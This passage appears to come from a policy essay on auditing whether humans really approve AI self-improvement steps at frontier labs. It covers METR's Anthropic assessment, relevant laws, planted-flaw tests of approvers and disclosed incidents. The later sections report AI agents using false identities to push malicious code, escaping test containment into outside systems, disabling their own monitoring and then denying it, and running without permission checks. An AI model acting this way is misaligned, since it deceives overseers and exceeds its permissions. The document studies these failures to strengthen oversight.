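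An audit like this examines past activity, so if it happens once a year, an unapproved model may have helped build several successors before anyone finds it. The comparisons that software can do would be far more useful if they ran every day, with people investigating when the records disagree.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

No outside body appears to have published an audit of this kind at a leading AI developer. The best example of deep access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

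The team saw measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, staffing data, and employee surveys. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team didn't try the unreleased models and hadn't asked to. One of the most useful pieces of evidence was the date each model became available to most employees, which a registry would routinely contain.

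Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

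These findings all concern speed. METR did not set out to check whether anyone had approved the changes behind the acceleration, and its summary of the data it received mentions neither a decision log nor a full list of checkpoints. The findings could have been the same whether Anthropic had approved every step or almost none.

Anthropic also had the right to redact any non-public information from what the public saw, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say where redactions mattered to its conclusions, but not what they covered. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Midway through the project, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. An auditor of approvals would need similar data on computing power to look for unregistered runs, so a company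 could ruin the audit by withdrawing such a check halfway through.

Redactions can be lighter than this. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

### What METR made of the company's own report

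METR could also compare the private and published versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The published version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below twofold and added that an overall speed-up of more than twofold seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

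METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Company policies often depend on thresholds, so even the small difference between 1.97 and 2 can matter. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, thinks Anthropic has met that threshold. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" it. If a law required approvals only above such a threshold, someone other than the developer would have to decide when the requirement began.

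### What the law lets an outsider see

California has the most detailed American rules on internal deployment. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 computing operations. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so having an agent retrain a large model in small stages doesn't exempt it from the law.

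These companies must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use and from models that get around human oversight. The framework must also describe how they review their safeguards before they use a frontier model "extensively internally". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) links the oversight provision to growing concern about AI systems that evade safety controls.

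Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office must keep these summaries confidential. If the company redacts a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction where it can, and keep the full text for five years. The law also bans materially false statements about these risks, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

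None of this gives an auditor a model registry or a decision log. A summary of a risk assessment may not mention any approvals. The more detailed transparency reports are due only when a company makes a model available to outsiders, so a model like Anthropic's Model 2 would never need one. A company must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, but the law doesn't require it to let those third parties trace models back to approvals.

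Even so, the summaries would give a regulator somewhere to start, and the five-year rule means some of the evidence should still exist when questions arise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy and advises California to strengthen its system of evaluators and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

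New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. An auditor also couldn't use its safety frameworks and incident reports to find out who approved a particular run.

The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to assessing serious risks throughout a model's life and to sending the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model by the time it goes on the market. Under the Act, the European Commission can demand documents and, in some cases, access to a model. But the Act's duties mainly concern models placed on the European market, so it is uncertain how far the Act applies to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

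The SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies, is the American proposal that would help an auditor most. It was still a discussion draft on 4 December 2026, with one Republican backer, according to Hashim and colleagues. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would also set up evaluations, under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Congress has not passed any of the three.

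Congress may be able to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted without passing a new law. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena could produce one report, but an audit of approvals needs regular access.

### Who would do the auditing?

Anthropic has started to offer regular access voluntarily. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The six-person team has company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

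The terms look better than those of the summer assessment. A Ukrainian report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes Anthropic as giving up any veto over publication. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. How this works for approvals would depend on the remaining categories, because the evidence for an approval includes a lot of compute and training information, which Anthropic's announcement describes as commercially sensitive.

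Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

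METR's record suggests that these ties haven't made it lenient. In May, a METR (2026) review found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Among other things, the review criticized a staff survey's small sample and framing. But Gyges is right about authority. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes redactions, which a bank examiner doesn't have to worry about.

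Payment creates a similar problem. Anthropic did not pay METR for the summer assessment, but it supplied free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given METR access and free model use. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Donations are one alternative to fees from developers, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If audits were required by law, it would be safer to have developers pay a levy to the regulator, which would choose and pay the auditors, so that developers couldn't shop around for a lenient one.

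The amount of work is manageable. For the developer in the earlier example, with 50 training runs a day, auditors who traced 300 models back and 300 approvals forward each year, at four hours apiece, would need 2,400 hours, or 400 six-hour working days. That is almost three times the effort METR put into its summer assessment, but only about a quarter of what six resident staff could do in a year. Auditing five developers this way would take eight people.

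Finding those eight people may be harder than paying them. An auditor who can judge whether an approval covered a particular reward function could also get a job at the company that wrote it. One member of METR's summer team had discussed a role at Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work. There are also few experts on AI policy. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its co-authors has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another co-author has moved to the California office that receives the reports on internal use.

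As a partial remedy, banking law makes senior examiners wait a year before they can work for a bank they examined. A similar wait for AI auditors would protect their independence but might put off the best candidates, because a year is a long time in this field. Higher pay and the chance to stay up to date through their own research, as METR's staff do, would help.

Auditors also have to protect what they learn, because a list of a developer's unreleased models, with their permissions and locations, would help a thief. METR reported two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key for using public models, and later methodically probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. If auditors worked only on the developer's machines, thieves would find less to steal in the auditors' offices, but the developer could watch which files the auditors opened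 and guess what they suspected.

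## How can one tell whether approvers really examined the change?

An auditor may match every model to a signed approval and still not know whether anyone read the files. To check, the auditor can look in the records for indirect signs of review, or plant a flaw and see whether the approver finds it.

### Signs in the records

Review time is the easiest sign to collect. Twenty seconds is too short for a 400-line reward function, but an hour doesn't prove careful reading. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software engineers as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated. The engineers spent longer on the labelled code, up to 60% longer for the more complex parts, but read it no more thoroughly. The researchers judged thoroughness by how far the eyes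 jumped, since longer jumps suggest skimming. They didn't measure whether the extra time helped the engineers find more mistakes.

A log that records only when a request arrived and when someone answered it is even less informative. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in public software projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the median delay rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think the requests were mostly waiting in a queue. The approval rate also rose, from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the reviewers wrote fewer comments, which suggests that they weren't taking more care.

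They think habit is the most likely reason for the extra approvals, partly because approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period. But they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, and the agents received updates that year, so the reviewers may have been right to approve more.

A refusal rate can be low whether or not the reviewer examined the proposals. Suppose 2% of proposals contain a serious flaw. A perfect reviewer will refuse about two in every 100, but has a 13% chance (0.98^100) of refusing none in a given 100, and a reviewer who signs everything will also refuse none. A high refusal rate can mislead too, because a manager who knows that someone is watching the figure can reject a few harmless proposals every month.

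Specific questions and comments are better evidence, but AI can write those too. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) covers twelve weeks of work at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead. On 14 October, one engineer approved eight linked changes within ten minutes, each with a written review of at least 459 characters. One of the firm's two engineers said that AI agents read the code and draft the reviews, and the engineer then checks their findings and decides. The approving engineer may have checked all eight changes properly before submitting the first review, but the times and text of the reviews can't show whether that happened.

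Both engineers told Manji that reviewing mattered most when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data. In one case, an engineer ran a test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed the automatic check. A reviewer who runs her own experiments leaves computing records, which a verifier could check. Agents could run the experiments for her, so the verifier should also ask her to explain the results.

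Approvers can be surprisingly open about skipping close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 64% of 203 developers said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without it. Those who gave agents more freedom tended to do this more, and the survey found no sign that they made up for it with other safeguards. Approvers would probably admit less to a regulator that could punish nominal approval.

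The length of the approval queue is also a sign of whether approvers really examined the change. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that extra approval requests can make oversight less safe. Someone who has just clicked "approve" on 300 harmless actions is likely to click it again on a harmful one, but could read every request if there were only five.

### A fictitious medical device

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has tested approvers by sending them a proposal they should have refused. The approvers were institutional review boards, the committees that review medical experiments on people. Kutz's testimony to Congress, *Human Subjects Research* (2009), describes how GAO's investigators invented a company, a researcher and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of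 products that pose a significant risk. The investigators sent the proposal and a forged medical licence to three private boards.

The first board approved the study by seven votes to none. It recorded in its minutes that the device was "probably very safe" and needed no risk assessment, because the investigators claimed the FDA had already cleared it. Nobody on the board checked the FDA's online database, which had no record of clearance. The second board asked to see the animal tests mentioned in the proposal, and the third asked for a diagram that the surgeon would use. The investigators lacked the expertise to answer and withdrew. A member of the third board later called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

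The first board's records would have satisfied a verifier who relied on indirect signs. The full board had met, asked for a change, received a new version and voted, but the change was simpler wording in the consent form.

GAO had picked boards that required little initial paperwork, and three boards are far too few to estimate how many others would approve such a study. The test was still informative because the investigators knew the right answer and could compare how different boards handled the same device. It also led Coast IRB, the board that approved the study, to agree to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies. About a month after the testimony, *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) reported the board's closure.

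### Rare flaws are easier to miss

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search for forbidden objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose four-fold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. People miss very rare items even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-screening game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

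Professionals also tend to miss rare problems in their real work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread the scans over nine months, so that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 scans in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed the first time, so those seven were visible on the scans. The single session differed from clinical work in other ways, but the researchers consider rarity the most likely explanation for the higher miss rate in the clinic.

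A manager who has approved hundreds of sound reward functions is in a similar position. Reading code takes more reasoning than scanning an image, so the effect may be larger or smaller for her. Still, a test in which half the files contain flaws would probably overstate the share of flaws she catches on an ordinary day.

Airports plant threats in two ways. In a covert test, an undercover official tries to carry a forbidden object through a checkpoint. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. In *threat image projection*, software adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must retrain.

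Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students searched for two rare letters, T and O, among similar shapes. Planting one letter helped them find more real examples of it, but had no effect on a letter that was never planted. In a further experiment, eye tracking showed that the students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, but didn't inspect more shapes overall. If every planted flaw in a reward function is a misplaced minus sign, managers may get better at spotting misplaced minus signs but not other flaws.

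Tests also aren't a substitute for a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra targets led to no more cancers being detected than having two people examine each scan.

### Tests of people who check software

Software researchers have planted defects in programs to measure how many of them people find. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), 30 people with AI assistance tested a program with 38 known defects, 37 of them planted. They found 6.5 each on average, ranging from none to 22, and together they found 33. People without AI did worse. Seven found nothing, and the best three found nine each. One person's review may therefore be weak evidence even with good tools, and several people working separately can find far more.

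None of these experiments tested the approvers at a leading AI developer. It is unclear whether any developer plants flaws to test its own approvers. A regulator could ask, or could make such tests a condition of relying on human approval. The EU's draft Annex 22 would require similar monitoring of human checks in drug manufacturing.

### A planted flaw in the reward function

In the running example, an outside auditor should plant the flaw. If the developer's managers did it, they could choose one that is easy to spot or warn the approver. GAO could test ethics boards from outside by posing as a customer, but an outsider can't submit a proposal to an AI company's internal queue, so the auditor would need help from one or two of the developer's engineers, who would have to keep the test secret.

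Suppose the reward function deducts points whenever the model tampers with a test. The auditor takes the agent's real file and changes one condition so that the deduction no longer applies if the model has moved the test to another folder. The file still runs and passes the automatic checks, but a model trained with it could learn to move tests before tampering with them. To make the flaw realistic, the auditor could base it on a mistake the developer has made.

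Before sending the file to the manager, the auditor writes a sealed note with the altered file's hash, the location of the flaw and the rule for what counts as a catch. The auditor gives the regulator a hash of this note. This prevents the auditor from changing the rule after seeing the result, and the developer from excusing a bad approval by falsely claiming it was a test.

The flawed file must never be used to train a real model. Evans and colleagues gave their planted scans fictitious names and numbers, and kept the results out of the hospital's official records. Here, the approval gate would refuse the flawed file's hash even if the manager signed it, and the auditor would check that this block works before the test begins. Once the manager had decided, the auditor would tell her about the test and she would review the real file. The decision log would contain her original entry and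 a later one marking it as a test.

The agent could accidentally give the test away. If the manager asks why the deduction depends on the folder, the agent may truthfully reply that it didn't write that line. The auditor could avoid this by sending the manager's questions to a separate copy of the agent that has been given the altered file as if it were its own work.

The auditor also has to decide in advance how to score the manager's response:

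| What the manager does | Catch? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, and identifies the faulty condition | Yes | She found the flaw |
| Asks about the condition and won't sign until she gets a good answer | Yes | The run can't start |
| Refuses because a test result is missing | No | She might have signed if it had been there |
| Approves on condition that someone fixes the deduction | No | The gate sees only an approval |
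| Signs, then reports the flaw the next morning | No | The run may have started |

A case at Bashi AI supports the fourth row, which may seem harsh. An engineer there approved two changes "with one precondition" each, and each change went through before anyone had met its precondition.

A manager who refused everything would never approve a planted flaw, so the auditor must also record whether she approves sound proposals. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the planted healthy scans. An AI developer's approvers should know that tests take place, as the radiologists did, but they should not know when.

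### How many flaws to plant

If the manager's true miss rate is *m*, her chance of catching all 20 planted flaws is (1 − m)^20. With a miss rate of 14%, she would catch all 20 about 5% of the time, so a perfect score lets the auditor rule out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 14%. To rule out miss rates above 10%, the auditor needs the manager to catch 29 planted flaws in a row.

| Flaws planted | Missed | Highest miss rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
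|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 29 | 0 | 9.8% |
| 46 | 1 | 9.9% |
| 59 | 0 | just under 5% |
| 299 | 0 | just under 1% |

In the earlier example of a developer with 50 training runs a day and 34 reviewers, each reviewer handles about 370 runs a year. Testing every reviewer 29 times a year would add about 8% to their workload, which would take nearly three extra full-time reviewers. The tests would also make flaws more common, so reviewers would probably be more alert. This would make their scores less representative, but the extra alertness is useful for as long as the tests continue.

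The auditor could instead spread 29 flaws across the whole team, so that only about one review in 430 would be a test. Evans and colleagues similarly treated the 14 radiologists as a single observer. But a team can score well even if one member is careless. If one of the 34 reviewers signed everything and the other 33 never missed a flaw, the team would still have a 42% chance of catching all 29.

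New generations of a model are too rare for this method. With four reviews a year and one planted flaw in each, planting 29 flaws would take more than seven years. The auditor could plant 20 flaws in a single review, but the results wouldn't be independent, because a team that skipped one folder would miss every flaw in it.

Planting several flaws in one change can help the auditor estimate how many real ones the reviewers missed. Suppose the reviewers find 15 of 20 planted flaws, along with 30 real ones. If real flaws are as hard to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about three-quarters of the real ones and missed roughly ten.

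### When a good score misleads

Planted flaws may well be easier to find than real ones, because auditors can plant only what they have thought of. In the experiment with 38 defects, researchers had used the program before, but the one defect that nobody had planted was not discovered until that study. If the planted flaws are too easy, the approvers will look better than they are. A bad score is therefore stronger evidence than a good one, since an approver who misses easy flaws will probably miss hard ones too.

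Reviewers may also learn to recognize tests. None of the radiologists reported spotting a planted scan, but each saw only about eight of them in nine months. A manager who gets a planted flaw every two weeks might notice that the test proposals arrive without the usual discussion among engineers. The auditor could check for this by asking managers to guess which past proposals were tests. If they guess much better than chance, their scores are unreliable.

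Even a fair score of 29 out of 29 shows only how the manager usually works. It can't show that she read the file for Wednesday's run, so the verifier still needs the records of that review.

An AI system may also understand a change better than the people approving it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of research papers. Some remarked that AI reviewers had examined the papers' code, which a human reviewer would not have opened. One scientist used an AI tool to check whether an AI reviewer's criticism was valid.

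*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents should take over inspecting code, with human approval kept for high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. The approver may then rely mostly on an AI's account of the change. Manji warns that a person who checks an agent's findings may share its blind spots. An auditor could test whether the approver depends on the AI tool's report by planting a flaw in the change and deleting any mention of it from the report. If the approver signs, they were probably relying on the tool to find such flaws.

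The auditor could also have a different AI model write the subtlest flaws it can. If the approvers miss nearly all of these, they lack the skill to judge similar changes, and their approval of such changes isn't substantive, however diligently they read. The developer would then have to simplify the changes, find better approvers or accept that human approval adds little.

### Approval obtained by deception

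An approver can examine a change carefully and still accept it because someone lied to her. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at Britain's AI Security Institute, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, the agent used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused to approve the code.

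The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and switched off some safety filters. It also can't yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. But it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because the outcome depended on human vigilance.

If the maintainer had given in, the records would have shown a genuine approval from an authorized person, for the right version of the code. A verifier could have found the problem only by checking who had argued for the change and whether those people existed. An AI developer should therefore record who recommended each change, and approvers should confirm important recommendations in person or through another channel that agents can't use.

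False information about who wrote a change can also affect the decision. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 111 students and 14 professionals chose between two fixes for each of four security flaws. AI had written every fix, but after each choice the researchers said that a human had written one of the two. Some participants switched to the supposedly human fix, though most ignored the label. An agent that passed off its work as an engineer's might therefore get approval a little more easily.

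Auditors can include false claims in planted-flaw tests. A proposal might cite a colleague's endorsement that was never given or a safety test that never took place, much as GAO's investigators cited an FDA clearance that didn't exist. The manager would pass if she checked the claim before signing. Good reviewers could fail this test. None of the three ethics boards GAO tested questioned the forged medical licence, including the two that saw how dangerous the study was.

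## How have failures of approval inside AI companies come to light?

A planted flaw can expose careless approval before it causes harm. Real failures at AI companies have instead come to light because a company searched its own records, an employee talked, a director asked for documents, or a witness testified in court.

No public case seems to involve exactly what the red line forbids. No outside rule yet requires approval for self-improvement steps, so a company that skipped it would have had no breach to report. In the closest cases, people skipped a safety review or AI agents did things nobody had permitted. The other cases are failures of different safeguards, such as filters, but show how long a failure can go unnoticed.

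### GPT-4 and the joint safety board

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review advanced models before their first release or later deployment, according to Microsoft. In winter 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the unreleased GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documentation and learned that the safety board had approved only one, according to TBPN Digest (2025). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, also reports that only one had approval.

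This was a failure of approval, and it resembles the running example because it concerned changes to a model. Toner needed no technical skill to discover it, only the right to see records that nobody had altered to fit the claim. TBPN Digest reports that she and another director, Tasha McCauley, felt they lacked the technical depth to judge the models' risks. They probably couldn't have found the problem by studying the enhancements.

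At about the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. Hagey reported that the directors found out when an employee stopped one of them after a board meeting.

A public clue also appeared on 23 November 2022, when a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and they may not have come from the unapproved test. The press noticed the complaint only three months later. Even then, nobody outside the companies could have learned from it whether the safety board had approved the test. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor to its new Bing chatbot, but had not initially revealed the Indian test, according to Semafor.

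The India test was one of the red flags that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Toner later said that Altman had often given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes. Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board by then, replied that he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues, and that an independent review had concluded that the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. His reply does not address whether the approvals existed.

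Another dispute about safety review emerged in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team said a new model did not need to go to the deployment safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No". According to AI Directory, she had checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's, and made sure the board reviewed the model.

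Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati's account describes a near miss rather than a failure, so if she and the lawyer meant the same model, they can't both be right. A dated record of the safety board's decision would show which account is correct.

In 2024, three people familiar with OpenAI's work said that members of its safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol for GPT-4o so that the company could launch the model in May. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. According to the Sun Journal, the three spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it accepted that the launch had been stressful. The tests did take place, so a verifier checking the log would have found nothing missing. But if the three were right,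 any approval may have been nominal, because it would have been hard to refuse the model after inviting employees to celebrate its launch.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters failed to cover about 50,000 people who used its human feedback platforms, because a setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. This was a failure of a safeguard other than human approval, since nobody had to approve each conversation. A verifier who asked for the log of suspicious conversations would have found none from these people, and might have taken that as a sign that the filters had checked their conversations and found nothing suspicious.

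Anthropic later had one of its models reread every message these people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from safety exercises, according to The Next Web. The company disclosed the problem in August, four months after the gap closed.

Anthropic's report also described failures in training, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes that description at length. In several reinforcement learning runs, the reward calculation accidentally included the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. The error affected about 5.1% of training episodes for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all such errors, then found more.

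Anthropic had also tried to keep transcripts from an experiment on deceptive behaviour out of its training data. The filters were misconfigured for several generations of models before staff discovered the error while investigating a recent model's behaviour. They suspect that every production model with knowledge of events after December 2024 learned from at least some of the transcripts.

In both cases, the training differed from what people had intended. Comparing hashes might not have revealed this, because staff may have accepted the same faulty code and settings that were later run. Someone had to understand what the code did, or notice odd behaviour afterwards.

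One incident in the report resembles the agent's secret run in the running example. An employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The task involved starting more agents, and old instructions made those agents run without monitoring or the usual permission checks, so approval failed as well as monitoring. Staff noticed only because an agent deleted other jobs on the cluster, apparently by accident. Otherwise, the agent might have continued for much longer.

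The report acknowledged that monitoring still didn't cover all employees. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, said the company had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

### Agents that crossed a boundary

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a containment failure in which models under test had escaped their intended controls and broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure led Anthropic to begin reviewing records of its own tests two days later, and it found that its models had also broken into outside systems. The earliest case dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress.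 Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught these incidents.

In October, OpenAI reported another kind of failure, in which agents on two internal coding tasks took routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. One agent later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

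OpenAI described both tasks, one of which took place on 3 October, in a report updated on 20 October. No automatic safeguard stopped either agent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026). OpenAI has since revised a review check for its coding agents. The company did not count the incidents among its most severe, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

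These were failures of monitoring, and arguably of approval too, because people had approved a coding task and the agents went beyond it. The agents had in a sense changed the system around their own model without permission, though this did not make it more capable. A security researcher quoted by EconoTimes warned that monitoring is unreliable when the monitored agent can disable it.

### The Midas Project's allegation

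California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to give it a risk tier from one to three for each kind.

On 14 September, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

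OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But according to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

The watchdog alleged that risk assessments were missing, which it could check by comparing OpenAI's published promise with the documents released alongside each model. It couldn't have checked for missing approvals the same way, because developers don't publish their decision logs.

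### How each case came out

| Channel | Case | Time until discovery | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own review | Anthropic's filters | Up to 11 months | Filters and logging |
| Company's own review | Unwanted transcripts in Anthropic's training data | Probably over a year | Data filtering |
| Company's own review | OpenAI's agents and their monitoring | At most 17 days for one task | Monitoring, arguably approval |
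| Company's own review, after a rival's disclosure | Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | About three months for the earliest | Containment |
| Damage inside the company | Anthropic's unmonitored agents | When other jobs disappeared | Approval and monitoring |
| Injured outsider | Rude chatbot in India | User complained in November 2022; press noticed three months later | Possibly approval, but the complaint couldn't show it |
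| Employee | Missing approval for the GPT-4 test in India | About a year at most | Approval |
| Employee | Rushed tests of GPT-4o | A few months | Possibly substantive approval |
| Director | GPT-4 enhancements | About a year at most | Approval |
| Court | Murati's testimony | Probably over two years until the public knew | Approval, nearly |
| Watchdog | OpenAI's missing risk tiers | About three months after the first release | Publication of risk assessments (alleged) |

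In their own reviews, the companies mostly found technical failures, which leave traces that software can search for. An employee, a director and a witness revealed the cases in which people skipped a safety review or tried to. Each knew that the model needed a review and had some reason to doubt that it had happened. A developer with few people in a position to notice could skip approvals with less risk of being found out.

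The table can't show how often approvals fail, because it contains only failures that somebody discovered and made public. Anthropic appears so often partly because it publishes long reports about its own mistakes. A company that never appears may have better safeguards, or it may search less and publish less. A regulator that counted every disclosure against a company would therefore punish the companies that search hardest for failures.

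Two independent searches could give a rough idea of how many failures remain hidden. Suppose a developer's own review finds 20 skipped approvals, and an auditor working separately finds ten, four of which the developer had also found. The developer's review caught 40% of the auditor's cases, so it probably caught about 40% of all cases, which suggests a total of about 50 (20 ÷ 0.4). Together, the two searches found 26 different cases, so about 24 remain undiscovered. The true number would be higher if both searches tended to find the same easy cases. The public cases are too few and too different for this calculation, but a regulator could require both searches.

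A leading developer may now release its next model within about two months, so a failure that takes three months to discover could already have affected that model.

### Would a company have to report a skipped approval?

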